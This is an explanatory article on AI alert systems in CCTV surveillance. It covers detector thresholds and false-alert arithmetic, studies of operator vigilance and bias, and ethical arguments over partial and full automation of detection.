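# AI alerts and human decisions in video surveillance

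## How detector and operator divide the work

Video surveillance, or closed-circuit television (CCTV), sends pictures from cameras in stations, shops and streets to a control room, where people can watch them live or search the recordings later. Control rooms usually receive far more pictures than their staff can watch. *Automatic Event Detection for Signal-based Surveillance* (Xu, Fookes and Sridharan, 2018) gives this as the reason the cameras are mostly used to reconstruct crimes after they happen.

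Some systems add software, called the detector, that analyses the footage as it arrives. The detector scores or classifies what the cameras show, and when a scene may matter, it sends an alert for a person to check it. The operator is the person who watches the cameras or receives the alerts, judges what is happening and decides how to respond. This division of work is called partial automation. Under full automation, the software would also trigger the response, for instance by locking a door or calling the police.

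The case for partial automation starts from the vigilance decrement, psychologists' term for the way people become less likely to notice a rare event the longer they watch for it. Software does not have this problem, but it makes mistakes that a person would not, and those mistakes largely determine what the operator's job becomes.

### One event, from camera to response

Suppose a traveller puts a suitcase down on an underground platform and walks away. The camera produces still frames, each a grid of numbers for the colour of each point. The detector uses these numbers to compute features, measurements that help tell the event from everything else on the platform: the object's size, how long it has stayed still, and how far away the nearest person is. It then combines the features into a score.

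A detector's score is usually not a probability. In *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection in Real-world Retail*, Yao, Rashvand and colleagues (2026) point out that detectors of the type they studied produce uncalibrated scores, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of theft. To choose the threshold, the score above which the detector sends an alert, someone therefore has to try different values on footage whose contents they already know.

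If the suitcase scores above the threshold, an alert reaches the control room. Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government adviser on security, recommends in its *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017) that one monitor automatically play the five seconds before the alarm and the ten seconds after it, while a second shows the live view. The operator can then steer a movable camera towards the scene. If the suitcase looks like a problem, the operator escalates the alert by passing it to guards, police or others who can act on it.

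The chain can fail in two ways. A false alert is one sent when the scene does not contain the event sought, for example when the software mistakes a cleaner's bin for luggage. A miss is a real event that goes undetected, either because the detector sent no alert (a crowd hid the suitcase) or because the operator looked at the suitcase and did not recognise what it was.

### Three kinds of detector

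The simplest detectors apply fixed rules. The British Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), a guide to test footage for such products that the Home Office distributed until November 2014, counts a bag as abandoned if someone brought it into view, put it on the floor or a seat, and left the detection area without it for more than sixty seconds, and the bag is still there. An operator who receives an alert based on such a rule knows exactly what set it off, but it is hard to write a rule that detects an intention to steal or to hurt someone.

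A second approach is to train a classifier on named behaviours. People label many clips as "fight" or "no fight", for example, and a learning program finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. Idrees, Shah and Surette (2018), in *Enhancing camera surveillance using computer vision*, observe that the events the police care about most are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and that many of them are hard to define in numbers. One of their examples is a murderous assault, which the software has to tell apart from a vigorous, friendly hug, though a person can do this at a glance.

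Anomaly detectors avoid the shortage of examples by learning only from ordinary footage and giving a high score to whatever departs from it. Yao and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 20 million frames of normal shopping, which six cameras recorded in an American shop over ten days. They tested three models on thefts that researchers staged in the same shop and on real thefts from its security archive. Given one frame of theft and one of normal shopping, the best model would score the theft higher about 87% of the time if the theft was staged and 63% if it was real, compared with 50% for guessing. Real thefts are presumably harder to detect because shoplifters try harder to hide what they are doing.

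Moving an anomaly detector to a new place can be even worse. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) built a deliberately simple detector that compares each frame with the most similar normal frames in its training footage. It ranked unusual frames above normal ones about 70% of the time on the scene it was trained on, but did no better than chance on scenes from other datasets. Rashidi also raises a problem that better software would not remove. The "anomalies" in the test footage, such as a bicycle on a footpath or a person running, are unusual, but an operator would want to hear about almost none of them.

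### A detector for street robbery

Cazáres Leyva, Gachuz Davila and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos*, built a classifier that detects only snatch-and-run robbery, in which one person grabs something from another and flees. It uses neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to interpret, to find people and their poses. But its output is based on measurements with plain meanings, such as the distance between two people, which makes it a good example of how a detector gets from a picture to an alert.

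The program first turns people into stick figures. One neural network finds each person in a frame, and another marks 17 points on the body, from the nose to the ankles. Further software follows each figure from frame to frame. The points jitter, so the program replaces each coordinate with a running average,

x̄ₜ = α·xₜ + (1 − α)·x̄ₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the newly measured position, x̄ₜ₋₁ is the previous average and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new measurement counts. Nothing in the picture marks either person as the thief. The program considers both possibilities and weights them by how much each person moves, on the assumption that thieves move more abruptly.

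It then measures how fast a wrist travels, how far an arm extends, how close a hand comes to the other person's torso or hips, and how quickly the two people separate. Dividing by torso height makes people far from the camera comparable with people close to it. The researchers ranked these features by how much they helped and kept the top ten. Nearly all of these measure distance, either between the two people or between one person's hand and the other's body. Hand speed was not among them. One should therefore expect false alerts from actions such as hugging a friend or buttoning a child's coat, which also bring a hand close to someone's torso.

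A random forest, here 500 decision trees that vote, uses the ten features to choose the label "robbery" or "not robbery". The labels flicker because a badly placed elbow in a few frames can change a handshake's label to "robbery" and back. The researchers therefore added a rule with two limits, which engineers call hysteresis. The program counts the robbery labels in a sliding window of about 0.4 seconds. The alarm switches on when the count reaches an upper limit and switches off only when the count drops to a lower one.

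For illustration, suppose the window holds ten frames, the upper limit is six and the lower limit is two. One stray robbery label has no effect. Six labels switch the alarm on, and the program sends an alert and saves a clip. If a passer-by then hides the thief's arm and the count dips to four, the alarm stays on, so the operator gets only one alert for the robbery. The rule cannot catch an error that lasts, so a hug that resembles a robbery for a full second also switches the alarm on.

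The researchers developed the classifier on 90 clips they had staged and recorded, and tested it on 47 clips from the internet. It recognised 10 of the 17 robberies and wrongly flagged 5 of the 30 other clips. Sensitivity, the share of real events that a detector or person catches, was therefore 59%. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, was 67% (10 out of 15).

Precision would be much lower on a real street, because more than a third of the test clips showed a robbery and robberies are far rarer than that on any street.

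### What rarity does to precision

A hypothetical site has 100 cameras and a detector that scores footage in ten-second windows. Each camera produces 8,640 windows a day, so the site produces 864,000. A real event happens once every four days and fits into one window. The detector has a sensitivity of 90% and sends a false alert in 0.1% of ordinary windows, which is far better than anything described above.

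It still produces about 864 false alerts a day, one every 100 seconds. It produces only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 true alerts a day, so about one alert in 3,800 is true.

Now suppose the site wants one alert in ten to be true, so that the operator has some reason to take each one seriously. The site can then have only nine false alerts for every true one, or about two a day. Over 864,000 windows, that is a maximum false-alert rate of about 2.3 per million, more than 400 times lower than before.

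A better detector could achieve this, as could a second AI model that screens the alerts, which some newer systems use. The easiest way is to raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more real events. How many more depends on how much the scores of real events overlap with those of ordinary windows. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the first row matches the detector above. The site has about 91 real events a year.

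| False alerts per day | Sensitivity | Events missed per year | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 864 | 90% | 9 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 100 | 75% | 22 | 1 in 530 |
| 10 | 56% | 41 | 1 in 73 |
| 0.8 | 34% | 60 | 1 in 10 |

In the last row, the detector misses two of every three events. False alerts have to fall below two a day because true alerts are disappearing too. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the figures are only a guide, but raising the threshold can only remove true alerts, never add them.

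One event every four days looks like a high rate for the shop that Yao and colleagues studied. Its security team supplied 53 real thefts from two years of footage, about one a fortnight, though there were surely others that nobody noticed. A false-alert rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve. When Rashidi set the threshold low enough to catch 90% of the unusual frames, the plain detector typically raised about 26,000 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames, even on the scene it had learned. This is not a forecast for a commercial product, which would use a stronger detector and merge neighbouring frames into one alert. But it does show that a detector can rank frames fairly well and still have no threshold that is workable for an operator.

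CPNI's benchmark for perimeter systems is fewer than ten false alarms per kilometre per day. CPNI warns that tuning a system to its site can take more than a year because some weather occurs only in certain seasons. It also warns that operators who receive too many false alarms become complacent and start to ignore true ones.

Where the threshold should sit depends on what the alerts are for. The Home Office built this into its scoring formula,

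F = (α + 1)·r·p / (r + α·p),

where r is sensitivity, p is precision and α sets how much sensitivity counts. For abandoned bags it set α at 0.35 if the alerts went live to an operator, and at 35 if they only triggered a recording for later analysis. Take one detector that catches 90% of bags with half its alerts true, and another that catches 50% with nine alerts in ten true. For live alerts the second wins, by 0.75 to 0.57. For recording the first wins, by 0.88 to 0.51. A false recording costs some disk space and a little of somebody's time later on, whereas a false live alert takes an operator away from whatever else is happening.

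Yao and colleagues found a further reason to keep a threshold that works. Resetting it after each model update improved their results by one or two per cent, but the false alarm rate then swung widely from one period to the next. An operator might well prefer a slightly worse detector that keeps the workload steady.

### Trusting the alert and trusting the silence

An operator can trust a detector in two ways. Compliance means acting as an alert suggests, and reliance means assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. The two depend on different properties of the detector. Compliance makes sense to the extent that alerts are true (precision), and reliance to the extent that real events trigger alerts (sensitivity).

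The imaginary site shows how much trust in alerts and trust in silence can differ. In the first row of the table, an operator has little reason to believe any single alert, yet can be fairly confident that an event will set one off. In the last row, an alert deserves attention, but silence is much less reassuring because most events no longer trigger an alert. An operator who moved from the first setting to the last without adjusting would trust alerts too little and silence too much. In practice, the two kinds of trust influence each other. People who have dealt with hundreds of false alerts may come to doubt the silence too, even if the detector has missed nothing.

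Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. An operator shows it by sending guards to a suitcase because the system has labeled it "abandoned", even though its owner is plainly standing beside it, or by ignoring a fight in full view because no alert has appeared.

### What alerting takes away and what it leaves

The detector searches the footage, and the operator reviews its alerts. The 100 cameras produce 2,400 hours of footage a day. Even with 864 false alerts a day and a 15-second clip for each, the operator would have only about 3.6 hours of video to review. The work would be dull, since almost every clip would show nothing.

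Some control rooms keep their screens blank until an alarm goes off. CPNI advises them to have someone check each stretch of the perimeter every five minutes anyway, because an intruder who moves slowly enough may never trigger the alarm. It estimates that one operator can cover 60 cameras this way, spending five seconds on each picture.

The operator still has to judge what the detected movements mean. The robbery detector can detect that a hand came close to someone's hip and that the two people then moved apart. Whether this was a theft or a joke between friends depends on things the ten features leave out, such as the look on the second person's face or what the two were doing a minute earlier. Similarly, CPNI wants operators to walk the site regularly so that they know what lies outside the picture.

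The operator is also responsible for the response. CPNI's guidance assigns all decisions and all escalation to a human. The operator has to decide whether to send a guard, call the police or keep watching while the event is still going on. Idrees and colleagues note that cameras lose their power to deter crime unless somebody turns up to deal with what they show.

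## What operators detect when they watch without alerts

The case for alerts depends on how badly operators do without them. Experiments suggest that operators miss a great deal from the start and only some get worse, whereas security firms often claim that an operator is almost useless after twenty minutes at the screens.

### Ninety minutes of video

Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time CCTV operators to watch a 90-minute video and report four types of behaviour. The video contained 18 targets, one every five minutes on average, and the operators found 55% of them. They found an average of 3.5 in the first half hour, 2.9 in the second and 3.6 in the third, differences small enough to be due to chance. The researchers therefore found no vigilance decrement in the operators as a whole.

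They then tested 31 students who had never done surveillance work, and split the operators into two groups by the kind of surveillance their employers did. The "generalists" mostly responded to alarms, and the events they dealt with were fairly easy to see, such as a person crawling under a fence. The "specialists" searched live pictures for small, quick movements, as the video also required. The averages below come from Fiona Donald's thesis on the same data, *Optimal characteristics of inserted graphic objects in stimulating CCTV operator vigilance*.

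| Group | Targets found, first half hour | Second | Third | Total out of 18 | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 students | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 7.7 (43%) | 6.7 |
| 13 generalists | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 8.0 (44%) | 20.8 |
| 29 specialists | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 (60%) | 13.5 |

The students and the generalists found about a third fewer targets in the second half hour than in the first, and did not recover. The specialists held steady for an hour and then improved, perhaps because they could see the time and tried harder towards the end.

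The generalists may have done worse at watching because they had less experience and training, rather than because they worked with alarms. They had about three years' experience, against nearly six for the specialists, and fewer of them had trained in surveillance skills. The researchers also divided the operators into these groups only after seeing the first results, so the difference needs to be tested again.

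All three groups reported many things that were not targets. About 44% of the specialists' reports were correct, compared with 28% of the generalists' and 53% of the students'. Working operators in general are probably less accurate than this, because Donald excluded about 25 of them for making too many false reports.

Some of the generalists' decline in reporting real targets may have been due to growing caution rather than fading attention. They made 10 false reports in the first half hour and only 5 in the last. Someone who becomes more cautious about reporting will report fewer real targets as well as fewer false ones, even if they see just as much. Caution explains less of the students' decline, since they made few false reports at first and only slightly fewer later.

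To try to keep operators alert, Donald inserted graphics into the video for 28 of the 42 and asked them to report these too. They spotted almost nine in ten of the graphics but found no more of the real targets than the other operators did.

In most control rooms, real events are much rarer than one every five minutes. *See no evil*, a review by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues of the mental difficulties of surveillance work, describes a British college campus where operators monitoring 11 cameras around the clock detected no incident in three weeks. Rarity itself makes people miss things. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, cited by Donald, people searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

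### The twenty-minute claim

A popular claim in the security industry is that people watching screens lose 95% of their ability to notice events after about twenty minutes, but the number varies. *Two-speed brains explain CCTV blindness*, an editorial in the trade magazine Security Buyer, says operators miss more than 90% of information and credits unnamed research from "several years ago". Ambient.ai, which sells software that monitors cameras, puts the loss at up to 90% of the activity on a single screen in *AI Strategies to Reduce MTTA in Physical Security Operations*.

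Some vendors do name a source. Avigilon's *Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023) cites Green (1999), a guide to security technology for American schools available from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Ambient.ai's page for its white paper *The Human Ceiling* cites the same guide and a 1948 study by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, in which subjects watched a pointer move around a dial.

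Green relied on experiments that Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, had run about twenty years earlier. Participants watched monitors for several hours a day, looking for particular events. After twenty minutes, Green wrote, most people's attention had fallen to "well below acceptable levels". The passage contains no percentage, and Green does not explain how the experimenters measured attention or what level counted as acceptable. Avigilon also attributes to Green the finding that performance declines twice as fast with twice as many cameras, which is not in the passage either.

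The guide supports a warning about long spells at the screens, but not the 95% figure, which doesn't seem to come from any study. In *How Many Camera Views Can Be Effectively Monitored?*, a thread on the video surveillance website IPVM, someone in the trade asked for the name, author and year of a real study. Nobody could supply them, though another participant offered a different figure, a loss of 50% every twenty minutes.

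The claim resembles a real finding but overstates the decline. In most vigilance experiments, according to Donald, detection falls during the first 20 to 35 minutes and then levels off. If Donald's operators had lost 95% of their ability after the first half hour, they would have found less than half a target each in the remaining hour, but they found more than six. Even the students and generalists kept about two thirds of their initial performance.

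### More pictures than anyone can watch

The camera-to-operator ratio is the number of cameras, or sometimes monitors, for each operator on duty. Macnish (2012) gives some British examples in *Unblinking Eyes*. Glasgow had eight operators for 420 monitors in 2007, or about 50 each. In 2011 Corby had two operators for up to 67 cameras, and Worcester had one for up to 100 monitors. Hodgetts and colleagues mention a control room where one operator could be responsible for 175 cameras.

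A high ratio of cameras to operators may not matter much if events last long enough. At CPNI's pace of five seconds for each of 60 cameras, a suitcase left unattended for five minutes will appear in front of the operator at least once. A street robbery that lasts ten seconds has a 5% chance of overlapping with the operator's look at that camera, and the operator may still see only the end of it.

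Operators can also watch several pictures at once, but they miss more as the number grows. Ambient.ai's white paper *The Human Ceiling* reports that people in the "classic" experiment, apparently the one Tickner and Poulton published in 1973, detected 84% of staged events on nine monitors and 64% on sixteen. Both figures are higher than the 60% that Donald's specialists managed on one video, most likely because the targets differed. Donald's specialists had to recognise subtle behaviour, and she notes that detection was much better in other CCTV studies where people knew what event to expect and could see it easily.

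More recent work also suggests that the number of screens is a poor measure of difficulty. Hodgetts and colleagues describe an experiment by Stainer and colleagues in which people detected less when there was more to see, whether in one scene or spread over several. So a single camera over a crowded station concourse could be harder to watch than a wall of screens showing empty corridors.

Operators also don't spend the whole shift looking at the screens. For *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), Keval and Sasse observed and interviewed staff at 13 control rooms, which they found full of conversation, ringing telephones and radio calls. According to Hodgetts and colleagues, sudden sounds draw attention even when people try to ignore them, and hearing one side of a telephone conversation is especially distracting because it keeps stopping and starting. A twenty-second call takes the operator's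 eyes off the screens, and afterwards the operator has to work out what has changed.

Operators also work long shifts. A typical pattern was four 12-hour days, two days off and then four 12-hour nights. In other studies that Hodgetts and colleagues review, operators did crosswords and read newspapers, and some said they needed frequent breaks to avoid "going wappy". These diversions may help. One theory holds that attention fades because people stop responding to a goal they have held in mind for too long, so a brief interruption could restore it. A phone call could therefore make an operator miss one event but help them notice the next.

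### Looking straight at it

Even an attentive operator looking at the right screen can miss something obvious. People focused on one thing often fail to notice another that they do not expect, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tested this with 84 soldiers who regularly monitored CCTV and 87 civilians who never had.

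Participants imagined they were responsible for an alleyway and described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. They watched four people quarrel, carry out what looked like a drug deal and steal a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she put a parcel on the ground and walked off, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder.

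In the questionnaire afterwards, 66% of participants failed to report the woman in the background correctly. The figure was 55% for the version with the parcel and 79% for the version with the pirate. Some participants had noticed somebody but got the details wrong, including one who remembered a man with a saxophone. If any mention of a background figure counts as noticing her, 39% missed her.

The soldiers did no better than the civilians, and performance did not differ significantly between the two-minute and 43-minute clips. This suggests that time at the screens is not the main reason people miss events. However, the long clip mostly showed an empty alleyway, so people may have rested their attention until the quarrel began.

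In a pilot test, Näsholm and colleagues told 20 other people to look for the woman with the parcel or the pirate, and all 20 succeeded. This is the most useful result for the design of alerts, because an alert that specifies what to look for, and where, could give an operator the same advantage. But an alert about the quarrel could make the operator more likely to miss someone else behind it leaving a parcel.

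### Deciding what is suspicious

After noticing a person, an operator must judge whether the scene is suspicious. Christina Howard and colleagues studied this judgment by comparing operators from Manchester City Council's control room with untrained observers. Both groups watched 80 one-minute clips of places such as a car park at night, a nightclub entrance and a cashpoint. They moved a joystick to show how suspicious the scene looked, while equipment tracked their eyes.

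The operators looked at the relevant part of the scene sooner but then took slightly longer to judge it, according to the summary in the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*. They waited for about two seconds, which the researchers think may be a deliberate way to gather more evidence and avoid false alarms. If so, pressing control room staff to clear alerts as fast as possible could train them out of a good habit.

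The operators also agreed with one another about ambiguous footage more than the untrained observers did. They may have learned what trouble looks like, or they may share a mistaken idea of it, and ratings of suspiciousness cannot show which.

In *How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise* (2023), Marchment and Gill screened 7,033 studies for tests of whether people can recognise suspicious behaviour. They did the review for the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British centre funded by the Home Office and the intelligence agencies. Only 11 studies qualified, and seven of those compared experienced CCTV operators with other people. The review found no significant difference between experts and novices, and accuracy seemed to be around chance level.

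This is hard to reconcile with Donald's finding that specialists clearly outperformed students. One explanation is that Donald told people which four behaviours to report, whereas the CREST review is about recognising that someone is planning or committing a malicious act. Practice may teach people to spot a quick hand movement without teaching them to read intentions. There were also only eleven studies, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that experience doesn't help.

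If the finding holds, it is also a problem for partial automation, because an operator who judges people's intentions no better than chance adds little to the alert. Marchment and Gill do find some evidence that training helps, and that people judge better in places they know, because they can compare what they see with what is normal there. This supports CPNI's advice that operators should regularly walk the site.

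### Whom operators choose to watch

Operators who cannot watch everything do not choose at random whom to watch. In 1995–96 Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong studied whom British operators singled out. Macnish reports that teenagers made up 39% of the people the operators watched, but less than 15% of the population. Among people watched for "no obvious reason", 65% were teenagers.

The results did not justify this attention. Teenagers accounted for 23% of the cases in which police went to the scene and 18% of the arrests that followed from the surveillance. An observed teenager was therefore less than half as likely as anyone else observed to prompt a police response. The numbers are small, and the 23% represents only ten incidents. There may also have been more teenagers than usual in the areas the cameras covered, and police often let teenagers off with a warning, which would lower the arrest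 figure. But neither of these easily explains why operators watched so many teenagers for no reason they could give.

The habit can also seem justified by its results, because an operator who mostly watches teenagers will mostly catch teenagers and miss an older shoplifter on the next screen. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that operators with too much to take in rely more on rules of thumb, which strengthens their personal biases. A high camera-to-operator ratio may therefore make surveillance less fair as well as less effective, and Macnish bases a moral argument for partial automation on both weaknesses.

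## The ethical case for alerts over full automation

Macnish, an ethicist and former analyst at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed his moral argument while working on a real detector. According to the University of Leeds' *Consultancy Ethics*, in 2011 he studied the ethics of a European research project called SUBITO (Surveillance of Unattended Baggage and the Identification and Tracking of the Owner).

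### What SUBITO detected

The project aimed to detect abandoned bags, identify who had left them and find out where those people had gone. Much of the work went into deciding when a bag counts as abandoned. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, describes three attempts to define this.

The first rule sent an alert if nobody was within two metres of the bag for thirty seconds. It failed because somebody in the test scenes was always close enough to prevent the alert. The second rule treated whoever was nearest when the bag appeared as its owner, and sent an alert if the owner stayed more than two metres away for thirty seconds. This worked better, but a traveller who left a suitcase with a friend while buying coffee would trigger an alert. The third rule therefore checked for the owner's companions too. The software inferred who was travelling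 together from how people walked, since companions stay closer together than strangers do.

Alerts appeared on a screen that showed all the camera views, with boxes marking what the software had detected. The operator could enlarge one view, rewind it and decide what to do. In tests on 15 staged sequences, the results were very good with one person and one bag, reasonable in busier scenes and poor in some scenes with only two people. These results overstate how well the software performed, because the testers counted a success whenever at least one of its modules gave a correct output.

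### Why it matters morally whether surveillance works

In the just war tradition, a state should not go to war without a chance of success, because war does harm that only success could justify. *Unblinking Eyes* applies the same reasoning to surveillance, which invades people's privacy. Macnish argues that if a system cannot achieve its purpose, the intrusion is unjustified, however good the purpose. The moral case therefore depends partly on how many events operators miss and how many innocent people they pick out.

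Macnish (2014) took the comparison with war further in *Just Surveillance?*, adding questions about the reason for the surveillance and the authority of whoever carries it out. In a reply, *Toward an Imperial System of Surveillance Ethics*, the sociologist Gary Marx (2014) praised Macnish for bringing coherence to a field that relied too much on emotional responses and unstated assumptions. The reply concerns the general framework, though, and people who accept it can still disagree about how much of the work to give to software.

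### Comparing manual, full and partial automation

Macnish compares manual surveillance, where the operator does all the work, with full and partial automation. He asks how much each can process, how prejudiced it is and how often it goes wrong.

A computer avoids the overload and boredom of manual surveillance, but it can only recognise what its program covers. Macnish gives the example of a program that raises the alarm when someone bends down beside a car for a while. That person may be breaking in, but may also be tying a shoelace, stroking a dog or having a coughing fit, and the programmers would have to anticipate each of these.

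*The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (Neyland, 2019) follows the development of another luggage detector, which made some odder mistakes. The software classed a wall as luggage. It also classed someone's head as a whole person, calculated from the small size that this person was far away, and so placed them in a forbidden area. An operator who can see the picture would quickly reject either alert.

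On prejudice, Macnish considers the philosopher Emrys Westacott's claim that machines can be fairer than people. A driver's race or manner might influence a police officer but not a speed camera. But suspicious behaviour is much harder to define than speeding, and programmers can build their own assumptions into the definition. SUBITO recognised companions by how people move and how close together they walk, which varies between cultures. Average walking speed, for example, is 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. Software based on European footage might recognise that a European has left a bag with a friend, yet send an alert when a non-European does the same. SUBITO's researchers acknowledged this risk, according to CORDIS, but neither they nor Macnish report measuring it.

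A prejudiced operator affects only the people on that operator's screens, while a biased program affects everyone it analyses. But programmers can correct a program everywhere at once.

Errors do more harm at some stages than at others. Macnish illustrates this with SPOT, an American programme in which airport officers looked for signs of fear or deception. Between 2004 and 2008, officers gave about 152,000 passengers extra screening, interviewed 14,104 of them and arrested 1,083, none for terrorism. The 13,021 people they interviewed but did not arrest had reason to feel harassed, whereas someone whom an operator looks at twice on a screen may never know about it. Under full automation, every false alert triggers a response. Under partial automation, an operator can dismiss false alerts before they affect the public, which also makes a lower alert threshold more acceptable.

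For these reasons Macnish prefers partial automation to both alternatives. But he sees a new danger that operators who trust the detector may approve its alerts without checking them. He suggests that false alerts could help, because an operator who knows that 60% of alerts are false will keep checking. This seems optimistic when events are rare. At the hypothetical site with one real event every four days, even a detector that caught 90% of events would have to send only one false alert every three days to keep the share of false alerts at 60%. Most detectors would send far more, and operators would be more likely to ignore the alerts than to trust them too much.

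### How much the operator should see

Macnish distinguishes two forms of partial automation. An "unblinkered" operator receives alerts and can also look at any camera, as in SUBITO. A "blinkered" operator sees only what the detector selects.

Privacy is a reason to blinker operators, so that they see only what the detector flags. Macnish imagines an operator, John, who sees his ex-girlfriend Jessica going into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys. If John were standing in the street, she could notice him and come back another day, but she cannot know that he is behind the camera. (Clive Norris, who studied British operators in the 1990s, suggested to Macnish that control rooms post photographs of their operators in the areas they watch.) If John were blinkered, he would see Jessica only if the detector had found something suspicious. Without blinkers, he might be even more tempted to follow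 her than if he had no detector, since he could leave the software to look for real trouble.

Macnish finds the effects of distance more mixed. Operators are in no danger themselves and have time to think or ask for advice, but they often cannot hear what people are saying and may wait too long before acting. They may also keep their prejudices longer because they never meet the people they watch. Blinkers increase this distance by taking away discretion, which leaves operators fewer chances to pick on people or to be sympathetic. Someone who wanted help from a blinkered operator might have to act suspiciously to get it.

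Macnish treats the good and bad effects of distance as roughly equal, which makes privacy the deciding factor. He concludes that within a partially automated system, more automation is usually better as long as it does not make the system less effective. In 2012 he thought it would, because detectors recognised so few kinds of behaviour, so he recommended leaving most operators unblinkered for the time being.

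### Whether the operator can correct the detector

The argument for alerts depends on operators making good judgments where detectors make poor ones. Operators can clearly see when the software has mistaken a wall for a suitcase, but Marchment and Gill's review gives reason to doubt that they judge well when an alert depends on what someone intends.

Showing operators only clips of alerts could make their judgement worse. The clips leave out most of what happened beforehand, and the operators never learn what an ordinary evening at the site looks like.

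A more serious problem is that operators who see only flagged footage can reject false alerts but cannot correct misses. Efficacy could fall without anyone in the control room noticing, and Macnish prefers more automation only if efficacy does not fall. Someone could review a random sample of the unflagged footage, with a small loss of privacy. But such a sample would rarely include real events, so the site would also have to stage some and count how many the detector flagged.

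### Prejudice in reading the alerts

Blinkers stop operators from choosing whom to watch, and Macnish reasonably expects this to leave less room for prejudice. But prejudice can still affect which alerts operators escalate. Suppose a detector sends 100 false alerts about teenagers and 100 about adults, and the operator escalates 30 of the alerts about teenagers and 10 of those about adults. Guards then stop three times as many innocent teenagers as innocent adults. If the detector had sent twice as many false alerts about teenagers and the operator had escalated the same proportion, the ratio would be six to one, because the two biases multiply.

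Macnish argues that an operator may notice that the detector is biased and report it, may share the bias and notice nothing, or may overrule a correct alert, for example by dismissing a middle-aged shoplifter because "only teenagers do that sort of thing". The first outcome is unlikely if the operator sees only the people the detector flags. If most alerts concern young men, that operator cannot tell whether the detector is biased or young men really do leave more bags unattended.

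Operators' choices about whom to film can also end up in the software. Macnish imagines a town with 5,000 shoplifters, of whom 2,000 are teenagers. If operators mostly film teenagers, programmers who work from that footage may build a detector that recognises only teenage shoplifters. It would miss the other 3,000, but the thieves it did catch would seem to justify it, just as they would seem to justify the operators' habit.

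### The case for removing the operator

If operators add little accuracy and some prejudice, full automation could eventually be more effective. Macnish's prediction that computers would probably lack human common sense for the foreseeable future now looks doubtful, because current AI models can often recognise that someone beside a car is tying a shoelace. He also warned that removing the operator would place too much faith in computers, but whether it would depends on how well they work.

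Full automation is easiest to defend when the rule is precise and the response is mild. For example, a station could have its detector trigger a loudspeaker message asking the owner of an unattended bag to return to it. A false alert would do almost no harm. At the other extreme, Macnish mentions a remote-controlled gun that fires once the operator authorises it, and a mistake with such a weapon could kill someone.

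Moral responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved, however accurate the software is. Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), a guide to ethical decisions for police forces, holds that software can log its output but cannot bear moral responsibility, and that explaining the output meaningfully takes human competence. This supports keeping an operator who understands the alerts and is free to reject them. An operator who approves everything would take the blame for decisions that the software had in effect made.

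### The case against automated suspicion

Partial automation could be the best of Macnish's three arrangements and still be wrong to use. If it catches too few real events to justify the intrusion, the right choice by his standard may be no surveillance.

The privacy argument also depends on what one compares the detector with. An operator who sees only alerts sees less than someone who watches every camera, but nobody does that. People have some privacy because some footage goes unwatched, and a detector takes that away by examining all of it. The philosopher Johan Rochel makes a similar point in EPFL's interview *Do we want our lives to be documented from A to Z?*, saying that cheap cameras and powerful AI have turned surveillance from passive to active.

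The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person. A program that only looks for stationary bags hardly fits that definition, but SUBITO did much more. According to CORDIS, it was designed to track everyone in view under an individual ID and to infer their companions and destinations. After an alert, it could search other cameras for the bag owner's face. John might see less of Jessica under such a system, but it would hold more information about her movements than he would ever have noticed. Her privacy would then depend on who could search that information and how long it was kept.

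Full automation may not make people feel less watched. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Schlund and Zitek that found people view algorithmic surveillance more negatively than human surveillance. It also cites a study that linked resentment of electronic monitoring at work to stronger intentions to misbehave there. Reactions to street cameras may differ, but it would be a mistake to assume that people would rather be watched by a computer than by a person.

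A more basic objection is that automated detection makes people suspects because they resemble a pattern. Macnish takes this objection seriously when the pattern is membership of a group. Even in an imaginary town where only teenagers shoplift, and 1,100 of the 2,000 teenagers do, watching all of them places 900 innocent people under suspicion. Rules about behaviour can have the same effect, since a rule about loitering with hoods up will mostly pick out teenagers. Defenders can answer that human operators suspect people on vaguer grounds, and that SUBITO's rule applied to anyone who left a bag. This answer is fairly convincing for luggage but much less so for an anomaly detector, which gives people high scores just for being unusual.

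Whoever runs the system can also change what it looks for. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes real-time alerts from wildlife cameras, warns that a system able to alert rangers to a poacher can also alert them to a resident collecting firewood. Similarly, software that links a suitcase to its owner could help someone follow members of a religious minority through a station. Having an operator check each alert does little to prevent this, because the operator can judge every alert correctly and still serve a purpose someone else chose.

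## Experiments on operators working with an unreliable detector

Experiments suggest that people who receive many false alerts do check the alerts they get, as Macnish hoped they would, but also dismiss a large share of the true ones, especially when they can't easily see the event for themselves.

### Alerts scattered across many screens

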